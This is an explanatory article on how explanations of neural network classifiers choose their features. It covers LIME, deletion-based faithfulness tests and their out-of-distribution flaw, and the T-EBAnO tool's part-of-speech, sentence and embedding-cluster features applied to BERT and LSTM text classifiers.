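# Model-faithful and human-understandable features in explanations of neural network predictions

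## What an explanation's features are, and the two demands made on them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers for text and images are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. The network turns each word or image patch into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes that list through a series of layers that each compute a new list from the last. It then outputs a score for every category. The intermediate numbers contain nothing that a person would recognize as a reason for classifying a review as negative.

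Most methods for explaining single predictions break the input into pieces and give each piece a number for how much it raised or lowered the network's score. These pieces are the explanation's features. They may be words, sentences, regions of a picture, all the adjectives in a text, or groupings drawn from the network's own embeddings, and the method's designer has to choose the unit before measuring anything. A human-defined feature has boundaries based on human knowledge. For example, a grammarian can pick out the adjectives without looking inside the network. Such a feature is easy to name, but it may not match what the network relies on. A model-derived feature takes its boundaries from the network's internal representations, so it follows the network more closely but may mean little to a reader.

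### Choosing the units

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method designed to explain any classifier without access to its internals, makes this choice explicit. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which presents the method, separates the features a classifier computes with from the "interpretable representation", the version of the input that a person will read. For text, this representation is a list of ones and zeros recording which words are present, even if the classifier uses embeddings. For images, the ones and zeros record which "super-pixels" (contiguous patches of similar pixels) are present, while the network receives three colour values for every pixel.

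LIME uses perturbation, which means changing the input and observing the output. Given a review, it generates thousands of copies with random subsets of the words missing and records the classifier's score for each. It then fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier's outputs. Here the surrogate is a weighted sum over the words present, and the fitting counts copies close to the original review more heavily. The explanation is a short list of words with their weights, which can be positive or negative.

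The procedure runs even when the units don't suit the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues note that their own method cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so a weighted list of patches cannot express what the classifier does. Overlapping features cause a related difficulty. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which describes an image classifier's evidence in words, gives the example of "cat body" and "striped pattern", which cover much the same pixels. Hiding one also hides the other, so the resulting drop in score may not show which of them the classifier used.

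Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, say that the representation "can make or break an explainer", and they complain that most work reuses whatever came with the first tools. Text is the easiest case because spaces already separate words, though a designer may prefer word stems or groups of words that need not be adjacent. Software that divides images along visible edges may produce patches that don't match anything a person would call an object. Tables of numbers need the most work. People think of "high sugar content" rather than 70 grams per 100, so the designer has to divide the sugar column into bands, and the choice of boundaries affects the explanation. If a band includes values on both sides of the point where the classifier changes its answer, the explanation will obscure that change, which is what the reader wanted to know about.

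### Faithful, plausible, understandable

A choice of unit can be judged by two qualities of the resulting explanation, which earlier work had often conflated. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. To show how far the two can diverge, they imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation, even though the highlighted text need not have had anything to do with the prediction.

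Experiments support treating plausibility and fidelity to the model as separate properties. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several ways of using explanations to guide the training of image classifiers. Two of them improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity. Another could make the classifier more robust against a misleading shortcut while the measured fidelity of its explanations fell. The practical worry is that a convincing explanation will lead people to trust a bad prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

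An implausible explanation can still be useful to a user. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible basis for its decisions rose from 12 to 25. The students could see that snow was an absurd reason for calling an animal a wolf because they could recognise the highlighted patch as snow.

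That last condition is understandability, which means that the intended reader can say what a feature refers to and reason with it. It differs from plausibility, since the students understood the snow but still rejected it, though many writers treat it as part of plausibility, as Sun (2026) does in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Readers may also fail to understand a feature, in which case they can't judge whether it is convincing. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that technical explanations were unintelligible to users even when algorithmically correct, and that two participants wanted explanations "linked to the care context". Understandability also depends on who the reader is, as a machine learning practitioner may cope with a small network of probabilities where a layperson wants a few weighted words.

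The features chosen for an explanation should be faithful to the model and understandable to people. Plausibility is a poor substitute for either, because judging explanations by their plausibility favors those that agree with what the reader already believed.

### How researchers test for each

Plausibility is the simplest to measure, because people can supply the standard. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembles seven text datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each label. One of its scores counts a model's highlighted passage as a match when the words it shares with a marked passage make up more than half of all the words the two cover. Specialists can also rate explanations directly, or researchers can compute how well the features match the specialists' criteria. None of these methods tests faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person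 who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

The natural test of understandability is to have people predict the model's output. In forward simulation, a person receives the input and the explanation, but not the model, and guesses what the model decided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a stricter version in which an observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. The test measures how much the explanation improves the prediction. Both works treat success as evidence of faithfulness. When the observer is a person, success seems to require understandability as well, so a failure doesn't show which of the two was missing.

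When an explanation is itself a model that can make predictions, like LIME's surrogate, researchers can measure its fidelity, the share of the classifier's outputs that it reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers that were simple enough to read and used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words. This is good evidence that LIME measures well, but the experiment could not have exposed a bad fit between the units of explanation and the model, because the classifiers and LIME both used words.

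Deletion tests are the most common check on faithfulness for explanations that only score or highlight parts of the input. The two standard ones come from DeYoung and colleagues. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted category on input x, and r for the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If a review's score falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and the words evidently mattered. If the highlighted words alone score 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A low sufficiency value is good because it means the highlighted words contain most of the evidence.

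### The flaw in deletion tests

The network learned from whole sentences, so when half the words in a review are missing, its response may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the loss of the words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the tester "deletes" a word by replacing it with a placeholder symbol. Every deletion then produces the same input, a lone placeholder, which never occurred in the training data. Every importance score is a comparison with the network's score for this placeholder, which depends largely on accidents such as the random weights that training started from.

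To see how much this matters, Hase and colleagues trained networks on the usual examples plus copies with most words removed, so that text with missing words was no longer unfamiliar. Accuracy on ordinary text dropped by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but the deletion scores changed far more. For explanations found by random search, comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower than on the ordinary networks. A sizeable part of the apparent importance had come from the way ordinary networks react to broken text. However, the retrained network is not the one somebody wanted explained. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes an alternative that reduces the mismatch without retraining. It blanks out only a fraction of each word's embedding, in proportion to the word's importance score.

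The problem is worse for images, because a removed patch has to be filled with something. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 84 per cent probability, cut it into 11 patches and covered all but one. The probability was still 78 per cent when each covered patch was filled with its own average colour, but 15 per cent when the patches were filled with black. The ten covered patches therefore seem to matter very little or a great deal, depending on the filling. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 explanation methods by a deletion test on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking also changed with the filling. None of the existing fillings they tried both removed the information and left an image that resembled the network's usual inputs.

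Even without these artefacts, the tests can disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third standard measure can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two measures. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which comparisons count, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's intended use. One use they consider is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which gives the principal reasons for the refusal. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless readers know which test produced it.

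### A correct measurement on the wrong unit

An explanation feature's influence is the original score minus the score after deleting it. This measure is exact for a classifier that only adds up word weights, because a missing word contributes nothing. Suppose "brilliant" counts +3, "dull" −3, "never" −2 and every other word 0. A total above zero means a positive review, and a total below zero means a negative one. "The brilliant cast never saves a dull plot" scores 3 − 2 − 3 = −2, so the label is negative.

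| Words deleted | New total | Influence | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | −5 | +3 | negative |
| dull | +1 | −3 | positive |
| never | 0 | −2 | tie |
| all adjectives (brilliant, dull) | −2 | 0 | negative |
| dull, never | +3 | −5 | positive |

The adjectives correctly get an influence of zero, since removing both leaves the score unchanged. But it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier does not use adjectives. The two adjectives have the largest weights in the sentence, with opposite signs, so they cancel. In a sum, a group's influence is the total of its members' weights, so it can hide individual effects of any size when their signs differ.

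Deleting "dull" and "never" together turns the label positive, with an influence of −5. This pair contains all the evidence for the negative label and fits the classifier much better than "adjectives" does, but it has no name and a reader would struggle to describe it. One word is an adjective and the other an adverb, and they share only the sign of their weights, which nobody could know without looking inside the classifier. Anyone can understand the feature "adjectives", but its influence is misleading even though it is measured correctly.

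Scoring words individually avoids the problem in this example, and anyone who saw those scores beside the score for adjectives would notice that they cancel out within the group. But individual scores are not always enough. In a real network, the contribution of "saves" may depend on whether "never" comes before it. Sun notes that scores for individual words cannot capture such interactions, which is why some methods score pairs of words or longer spans.

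### Two other trade-offs

This tension differs from the older one between accuracy and interpretability, which arises when choosing a model. A hospital, for example, might accept more mistakes to use a short list of rules that its staff can understand instead of a neural network. Designers choose an explanation's features after the model is finished. Whether they explain a review classifier by adjectives or by single words, its predictions and accuracy stay the same.

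Nor is it the same as the trade-off between faithfulness and length. LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the classifier f on inputs near the one in question, π defines what counts as near, and Ω measures the complexity of g, for instance the number of words with a non-zero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the fidelity-interpretability trade-off. Allowing more words can bring the surrogate closer to the classifier and leaves the reader with more to take in. The units stay fixed throughout, however, and in the case of the sepia photographs a longer list of patches would be no help.

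Smoothness raises a similar issue for images. Some methods compute how sharply the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and the resulting maps tend to look like static. Other methods smooth them. According to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), much of the graininess is real, because networks built from a common component called ReLU respond to very fine detail. Smoothing in effect explains a softened stand-in for the network, and the paper measures the discrepancy between the two as an "explanation gap". Networks trained with a softer version of ReLU produced cleaner raw maps. The feature is still the individual pixel in both the grainy and the smooth maps.

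## Three kinds of text feature on one model: how T-EBAnO works

In the toy review classifier, "dull" and "never" together held all the evidence for the negative label, but only someone who could read the weights would have grouped them. Nobody can read a real network's weights that way, so T-EBAnO (Text-Explaining Black-box Models), a program from the Polytechnic University of Turin, looks for such groups in the network's embeddings. It also tests grammatical groups, such as all the adjectives, on the same prediction and with the same measure. *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2022) describes the program. Greco's master's thesis, *Explaining black-box models in the context of Natural Language Processing* (2019), describes an earlier version and explains several of the design choices more fully.

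Both works apply the method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns general regularities of English by guessing missing words in a large body of text. A developer then trains it further on a particular task, in this case labelling IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. The trained network is right 86 per cent of the time. One example review reads, "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." BERT labels it negative with a probability of 0.99.

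### Two definitions of "meaningful"

Ventura and colleagues want the program to find "meaningful" sets of words. They call a set meaningful for the model if changing or deleting its words substantially changes the prediction, and meaningful for a user if the user "can easily understand and use it" when making a decision.

These definitions roughly match faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test, and understandability. T-EBAnO computes an influence score for every candidate set of words, but it doesn't measure how well users understand the set. A set counts as understandable because of the rule that produced it or because it is short. The only check with readers is a survey that the team ran afterwards.

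T-EBAnO uses sets of words because single words often have too little effect. Ventura and colleagues object that LIME and similar tools measure words one at a time, though deleting one word from a long review may hardly change the prediction. Testing every word is also slow and ignores how words combine. But deleting words in groups requires deciding which words belong together. Greco points out that this is easier for photographs, where the pixels of one object form an obvious group. (T-EBAnO grew out of a program for explaining image classifiers.) Words might be grouped because they share a sentence or have similar meanings or embeddings, and Greco warns that such groups are harder to make understandable.

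### Parts of speech and sentences

For part-of-speech features, T-EBAnO runs a standard grammatical tagger over the text and sorts the words into five groups, each of which is one feature: adjectives, nouns, verbs, adverbs and everything else. Greco's version had eight groups because it split "everything else" into pronouns, conjunctions, interjections and a small remainder. The groups are deliberately coarse. For example, "adjectives" includes comparatives and superlatives, which a tagger normally marks separately. Greco expected that finer categories would require testing more deletions, each with less influence, and would be harder to combine.

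The feature is always the whole group, because its purpose is to measure how much an entire part of speech matters. Ventura and colleagues see this as a way to check that the network relies on the right kind of evidence. In their view, a well-trained sentiment classifier usually relies on adjectives, so adjectives should be the most influential group. This expectation comes from the reader, and nothing about the network guarantees it. A reviewer who writes "I walked out" has condemned the film without using an adjective, and a classifier that recognises this is working well. Finding that adjectives matter therefore makes a prediction more plausible but does not show that it is sound.

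Sentence features are simpler, since each sentence in the text is one feature. They are meant to show whether the network has captured and used the complete meaning of a sentence. Greco considers them probably the easiest of the three kinds to understand, because the reader gets a whole statement instead of scattered words. Their drawback is that they don't grow with the text. The adjective feature includes more words in a long review than in a short one, but a sentence feature is still one sentence, perhaps out of 40.

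T-EBAnO also deletes features in pairs. The five grammatical groups give ten pairs, such as adjectives with verbs, and a review of ten sentences gives 45 sentence pairs. It never pairs a grammatical group with a sentence, on the grounds that each kind of feature covers a different aspect of the text.

### The influence index

To score a feature, T-EBAnO deletes its words, runs the network on the remaining text and compares two probabilities. Write p_o for the probability of the predicted label on the original text, and p_f for the probability of the same label after the deletion. The index, nPIR (normalized Perturbation Influence Relation), is

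nPIR = softsign[(p_o − p_f) × (p_o/p_f + p_f/p_o)], where softsign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

The first factor is the plain drop in probability, which DeYoung and colleagues call comprehensiveness. The second makes the index sensitive to proportions. It equals 2 when the two probabilities are the same and grows as one becomes a small fraction of the other. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives an index of 0.15, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 gives 0.48, although both are drops of 0.09. Softsign then maps the product to a value between −1 and 1. A positive value means the deleted words supported the label, a negative value means they counted against it, and a value near zero means deleting them made little difference.

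Suppose that deleting a feature lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.60. The drop is 0.39, and the two ratios are 1.65 and 0.61, which add up to 2.26. The product is 0.88, and 0.88/1.88 gives an nPIR of 0.47. Other cases work out as follows for a classifier with two labels:

| Probability before | Probability after | nPIR | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.15 | unchanged |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.47 | unchanged |
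| 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.50 | unchanged |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.55 | tie |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 | changed |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.18 | changed |

Ventura and colleagues call a feature "highly influential" if its nPIR is at least 0.5, and the program automatically shows users only the features that reach this threshold. The threshold does not reliably identify the features whose removal changes the predicted label. If removing a feature lowers the probability of a confident prediction to about 0.56, the feature reaches the threshold even though the network still prefers the original label. If removing a feature lowers the probability of an unsure prediction from 0.60 to 0.49, the label changes, but the feature's nPIR is only 0.18.

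In the short review, deleting the two adjectives, "awful" and "bad", turns the label positive and gives an nPIR of 0.998, while deleting the sentence "This film was very awful" gives 0.000. Ventura and colleagues conclude that this sentence does not justify the prediction alone, but the result shows only that the network still predicts a negative label without it. The test of whether the sentence is sufficient is to delete the other sentence in the review. Greco tried both deletions, and neither influenced the prediction. Each sentence is therefore enough for a negative label, and because one always remains when the other is deleted, neither is scored as influential. Deleting both would not help, since that would delete the whole review.

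T-EBAnO can also replace words with their opposites instead of deleting them. Greco added this option because deleting "good" from "this is a good film" leaves "this is a film", which a person would call neutral but the network has to label positive or negative. Swapping in "bad" gives a clearer test. In the short review, replacing "awful" with "nice" and "bad" with "good" produces an nPIR of 0.999. The method fails when a word has no natural opposite. For the verbs, the program replaced "was" with "differ" and "have" with "lack", which produced nonsense and a score of 0.000. Opposites also help little when the labels are topics such as sport and business. Ventura and colleagues therefore used deletion for all their main experiments.

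### Clusters from the network's embeddings

The third kind of feature, multi-layer word embedding (MLWE), takes its groups from inside the network. BERT breaks rarer words into fragments, or "word pieces", and each of its 12 layers produces 768 numbers for every piece. From these T-EBAnO builds its groups in five steps:

1. It takes the outputs of the last four layers and adds them together, which leaves one list of 768 numbers for each piece.
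2. It averages the lists of all pieces that belong to the same word.
3. It shortens each word's list by principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and discards the others. Greco kept 30 numbers out of 768.
4. It sorts the words into K clusters with an algorithm known as K-means. This starts from K random points, assigns every word to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its words and repeats. T-EBAnO does this separately for every whole number K from 2 to √(n + 1), where n is the number of words in the text (including punctuation marks, if the network uses them).
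5. It deletes each cluster in turn and computes its nPIR.

Ventura and colleagues chose the last four layers because earlier research found that the later layers hold most of the information about context. They expected the final layer alone to be too specific and the first layers too general. Because the embeddings depend on context, a word that appears twice may have two different embeddings and end up in different clusters. T-EBAnO therefore records the position of every word and treats repeated words as separate items.

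The upper limit on K is a compromise. If a long text had only two or three clusters, each would mix influential words with many that have no effect. Allowing as many clusters as there are words would take too long and would not be useful. For a text of 99 words, K runs from 2 to 10, which gives 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 54 clusters, and so 54 runs of the network before any pairing. An exhaustive search would have to try every possible group of words, about 6 × 10²⁹ of them. MLWE avoids that search by grouping words with similar embeddings, which works to the extent that those words also affect the prediction in similar ways.

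The boundaries of an MLWE feature come from the network's numbers, but a person's sense of which words go together helped to decide how the program processes those numbers. After looking at many examples, Greco preferred principal component analysis to simpler ways of rescaling the embeddings because it seemed to produce "more homogeneous groups of words".

### Choosing which cluster to show

T-EBAnO needs a way to choose among dozens of overlapping clusters. The most influential one is a poor choice, because a cluster containing nearly the whole text would usually score well. Ventura and colleagues therefore combine influence with brevity in a "feature informative score". For a cluster of k words in a text of n words,

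score = 0.6 × nPIR + 0.4 × (1 − k/n)

with any negative result set to zero. The program finds the best cluster for each value of K and shows the user the best of those.

In one example, a network labels the nine-word text "Yesterday I saw a movie that positively surprised me" as positive. The square root of 10 is a little over 3, so T-EBAnO tries two clusters and then three.

| Number of clusters (K) | Words in the cluster | nPIR | Score |
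|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.990 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.911 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.267 |

The published table gives 0.228 for the four-word cluster, apparently a misprint. The best cluster at K = 2 scores 0.6 × 0.990 + 0.4 × 6/9 = 0.861. The best at K = 3 has two words and scores 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 7/9 = 0.911, so T-EBAnO shows it to the user. Deleting either cluster has almost the same effect on the network, so the two-word cluster's lead of 0.05 comes mostly from having one word fewer (about 0.044) and only slightly from its greater influence (0.005).

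The score replaced an earlier one that Greco introduced. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2021) still used the earlier score, which divided each cluster's nPIR by its number of words, then rated each value of K by the difference between its highest and lowest results. This strongly favoured very small clusters. A four-word cluster with an nPIR of 0.984 scored 0.246 per word, so a single word with an nPIR of 0.30 could outrank it, even if deleting the four words reversed the label and deleting the single word did not.

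The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are a matter of preference. Ventura and colleagues tried seven settings on 512 news articles that a BERT network had sorted by topic. With a weight of 0.2 on influence, the chosen clusters had an average nPIR of 0.31 and covered 11 per cent of the text. With a weight of 0.8, these rose to 0.64 and 31 per cent. The default of 0.6 gave 0.61 and 25 per cent. Ventura and colleagues acknowledge that no value was clearly best, that 0.4 also looked good, and that users may want to choose their own.

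A cluster can score up to 0.4 just for being short. In a text of 200 words, a single word with no influence scores 0.398, and a cluster containing half the text needs an nPIR above 0.33 to score higher. The highest-scoring cluster is therefore not always influential, although the separate threshold of 0.5 keeps the program from showing weak features by default.

The brevity term is also the only part of the calculation that accounts for the user. Ventura and colleagues reason that smaller clusters are easier to understand. That is true, but the term only trades faithfulness against length, as LIME does, and doesn't measure whether the reader can say what the words have in common. A cluster of two synonyms gets the same score as a cluster of two unrelated words if the clusters are equally influential.

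### What "inner knowledge" means

Ventura and colleagues call MLWE the most powerful of the three techniques because it draws on the "inner knowledge" the network has learned. They reason that the network treats words with similar embeddings as closely related, and that such words, as a group, are "most probably" influencing the prediction. Greco is slightly more cautious, suggesting that words with similar embeddings probably have similar meanings and so can influence the prediction as a group.

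Either way, the argument infers how the network uses words from how it represents them, and these can differ. For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the classifier ignores the first and adds up the second across words. Words at (10, 1) and (10, −1) are close together but push the prediction in opposite directions, while words at (10, 1) and (−10, 1) are far apart but have the same effect. K-means would group the first two. Principal component analysis could make matters worse, because it keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most and might discard the only number the classifier uses.

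BERT's embeddings have far more than two dimensions, and they carry information about grammar and subject matter as well as sentiment. Another complication is that, in Greco's version, the classification layer takes its input only from a special marker that BERT adds to the text. The final layer's outputs for the words therefore don't affect the prediction, yet they are one of the four sets of numbers that T-EBAnO adds together. The outputs of the three layers before it do affect the prediction, because the final layer uses them to compute its output for the marker.

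The short review shows that words the network represents similarly may not all matter to its prediction. MLWE's best cluster contained "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie" and had an nPIR of 0.984. The adjectives alone scored 0.998, so "was" and "movie" evidently added nothing. T-EBAnO applies its informativeness score only to clusters, but the same formula would give the adjectives about 0.94 and the cluster about 0.87 (counting the 13 words and no punctuation). In this example, the grammatical category identified the important words more precisely than the network's embeddings did, and it has a familiar name. MLWE would do better on a text in which only some of the adjectives mattered, because it can pick out part of a grammatical category or combine words from several.

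The link between an MLWE feature and the network's behaviour comes mainly from the deletion step. T-EBAnO uses the embeddings to form candidate groups of words, then chooses between them by how the network responds when each is deleted. Greco considered choosing K by a standard measure of how compact and well separated the clusters are, but rejected it because the aim was to find influential groups, even if the clusters were untidy. Grammatical groups go through the same deletion test, but a text of 99 words yields only five of them, compared with 54 clusters, before pairing. A method that tries more groups has a better chance of finding an influential one, even if it forms them at random.

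Ventura and colleagues tested that possibility by comparing MLWE with at least five times as many random groups of words. The highly influential groups that MLWE found tended to be smaller than the random ones, so similarity between embeddings gives some information about which words matter together. But this result doesn't show that all the words in a cluster matter.

This affects the summaries that T-EBAnO produces for a whole label, such as the words that most often lead BERT to call a review negative. The program builds these from MLWE features alone, because they are the only kind that uses the network's internal representations. For each text, it takes the most influential cluster and credits every word in it with the cluster's full nPIR. It then averages each word's credit over all texts with that label. If the cluster from the short review were the most influential one, "was" and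 "movie" would each receive 0.984, the same as "awful". A second score subtracts a word's average credit under the other labels, but this removes words like "was" and "movie" only if they are about as common there.

The network's design also affects how much of its knowledge the clusters can reflect. Ventura and colleagues applied T-EBAnO to a classifier of toxic online comments that uses an LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word and carries information forward. MLWE forms its clusters only from this network's single embedding layer, which assigns 300 numbers to each word before the LSTM layers process them. The layer's starting values came from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors based on how often words occur near each other in ordinary text. A word has the same embedding wherever it appears, so MLWE cannot separate an insulting use of "black" from a neutral one in the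 same comment. The LSTM layers take context into account, but MLWE does not use their outputs. Unless training changed the GloVe vectors substantially, the clusters mostly reflect general English usage, and MLWE would group the words in much the same way for a network trained on film reviews from the same starting vectors.

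## What the three kinds of text feature found, alone and together

Ventura and colleagues ran T-EBAnO on 400 film reviews that BERT had labelled as positive or negative, and on 2,250 online comments that the LSTM classifier had labelled as toxic or clean. For each text and each kind of feature, they recorded whether at least one feature was "highly influential", meaning that its nPIR was 0.5 or more. For the reviews, they counted single features first and then added pairs. The figures for the comments include pairs.

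| Feature kind | BERT, single features | BERT, with pairs | LSTM, all comments | LSTM, toxic | LSTM, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 33% | 70% | 53% | 98% | 8% |
| Sentence | 22% | 30% | 39% | 76% | 2% |
| MLWE | 75% | 86% | 55% | 98% | 12% |
| Any kind | 80% | 90% | 58% | 99% | 15% |

On BERT, single MLWE clusters succeed more than twice as often as single parts of speech. Pairing features helps parts of speech most, and MLWE's lead over them shrinks to 16 points. On the LSTM, that lead is only 2 points.

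Several things differ between the two experiments, and any of them could have reduced the lead. The BERT clusters reflect each word's context, while the LSTM clusters do not, because they are built from GloVe vectors. The task may also matter. When the evidence is in words like "fool" and "racist", a grammatical tagger can find it about as well as the embeddings can. In one comment that the LSTM classified as toxic, the writer complains of being called a racist for criticising a black man and a sexist for criticising a woman. Deleting the adjectives and nouns gave an nPIR of 0.839, deleting the best cluster gave 0.883, and the two sets of words were very similar. MLWE also had fewer clusters to choose from in the comments, because T-EBAnO tested about 70 features per comment, compared with 250 per review.

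The results also leave little room for a difference to show, because both kinds of feature succeed on 98 per cent of toxic comments and fail on nearly all clean ones. Ventura and colleagues suggest that a comment counts as clean unless particular words make it toxic. Deleting words from a clean comment therefore usually leaves it clean. Only an experiment with both networks on the same texts could separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the task.

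### More candidates, more chances

These success rates favour MLWE, which tests far more groups of words than the other kinds do. For a 200-word review, it forms 104 clusters, compared with five grammatical groups.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of the five grammatical groups has the same independent chance p of reaching an nPIR of 0.5. If 33 per cent of reviews have at least one success, then 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.33, so p is about 0.08. With eighteen tries at that rate, 76 per cent of reviews would have at least one success, which is about what MLWE achieved. The calculation exaggerates the advantage of extra tries, because many clusters are near-copies of each other and the average cluster is smaller than the average grammatical group. Still, the gap between 33 and 75 per cent doesn't by itself show that the network's embeddings are a better guide than grammar.

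Pairs of grammatical groups raise a similar problem. The five groups cover the whole text, so removing a pair deletes 40 per cent of it on average. Ventura and colleagues think pairs work because they capture more complex concepts, such as "bad" with "film", but a network may also change its answer because so much of the text is missing.

Ventura and colleagues compared MLWE's groups of words with random groups in 512 film reviews and 512 news articles. For each text they formed five random groups of every size from one word up to 80 per cent of the words. This gave about 460 groups per review, with an average nPIR of only 0.10. They then used MLWE's own score to pick the best random group for each text. Among groups with an nPIR of at least 0.9, three quarters of MLWE's contained less than 35 per cent of the review, while three quarters of the best random groups contained less than 55 per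 cent. For news articles the figures were 50 and 70 per cent.

The random search had more small groups to choose from than MLWE had clusters of any size. Its 460 groups per review imply an average review length of about 115 words, so roughly 100 of the groups had 20 words or fewer, while MLWE would form only 54 clusters in total. Extra tries therefore cannot explain why MLWE's groups were more compact. But the control does not show how much of MLWE's 75 per cent comes from extra tries, because it compares the sizes of successful groups and not how often each method succeeds.

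In a second comparison, Ventura and colleagues trained two new BERT networks and tested MLWE against LIME and SHAP. SHAP, another widely used method, scores each part of a text by its average effect when combined with different selections of the other parts. On film reviews, the cluster MLWE chose covered about 20 per cent of the words, so they also deleted the 20 per cent that each of the other two methods scored highest.

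| Texts | Share of words deleted | MLWE | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | about 20% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| News articles | about 30% | 75% | 60% | 61% |

The last three columns give the average fall in the probability of the original label. T-EBAnO was also faster, taking 38 seconds per review against 304 for LIME and 484 for SHAP. However, the test closely resembles the one MLWE uses to pick its cluster, whereas LIME and SHAP never tested their top 20 per cent as a group. The result is good evidence that listing the highest-scoring words is not the best way to find a set of words that matters jointly, but weaker evidence that MLWE is more faithful in general.

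### Two reviews

Ventura and colleagues examine two reviews closely. The first reviewer finds the film *The Guardian* derivative but recommends it, with a score of "7 of 10 but almost a 6". The correct label is positive, but BERT classifies the review as negative with a probability of 0.99. The second reviewer attacks an old comedy in which Barbara Stanwyck plays a magazine writer who lies about her life. BERT correctly classifies this review as negative, also with a probability of 0.99. The values in the last column below follow from the nPIR and that starting probability.

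| Review | Words deleted | nPIR | Probability of "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | all adjectives | 0.884 | 0.12 |
| *The Guardian* | one sentence | 0.663 | 0.36 |
| *The Guardian* | "there", twice (MLWE) | 0.651 | 0.37 |
| Stanwyck comedy | all adjectives | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Stanwyck comedy | all verbs | 0.137 | 0.91 |
| Stanwyck comedy | all adjectives and verbs | 0.915 | 0.08 |
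| Stanwyck comedy | one sentence | 0.638 | 0.39 |
| Stanwyck comedy | best cluster (MLWE) | 0.899 | 0.10 |

For *The Guardian*, MLWE's best cluster is two occurrences of the word "there". Deleting both changes the label to positive. The word is easy to understand but isn't a plausible reason for disliking a film, so Ventura and colleagues reasonably conclude that the prediction deserves little trust. However, BERT may not have been using "there" as evidence. Without the word, one sentence begins "How many movies are that you can think of", and the broken grammar may have changed the label. Hase and colleagues identified this flaw in deletion tests.

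Ventura and colleagues are also suspicious of the strong effect of deleting the adjectives in this review, because they include general words such as "many", "other" and "big". But the feature includes every adjective, and the review uses "bad" twice, so one would expect deleting them all to have a strong effect on a sensible classifier.

In the Stanwyck review, adjectives have no influence and verbs have little, yet deleting both reverses the label. Scoring each part of speech separately could not reveal this interaction. MLWE's cluster has nearly as much influence with far fewer words, but those words come from different sentences and parts of speech, and Ventura and colleagues call them "an apparently random pool of words". They still say that the cluster makes the explanation easier to understand, because it is shorter. A reader would probably learn more from the single sentence that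 also reverses the label, in which the reviewer complains that classic films trivialised marriage. Its influence is lower, 0.638 against 0.899, but it is a recognisable criticism, and the reader can judge whether it should count against the film.

Parts of speech show what kind of wording the prediction depends on across the whole text, while sentences show where the text makes a point that the prediction depends on. Clusters can identify particular words that nobody thought to test. For example, MLWE showed that a third network, ULMFit, relied on the name of the Reuters news agency to label one news article "business".

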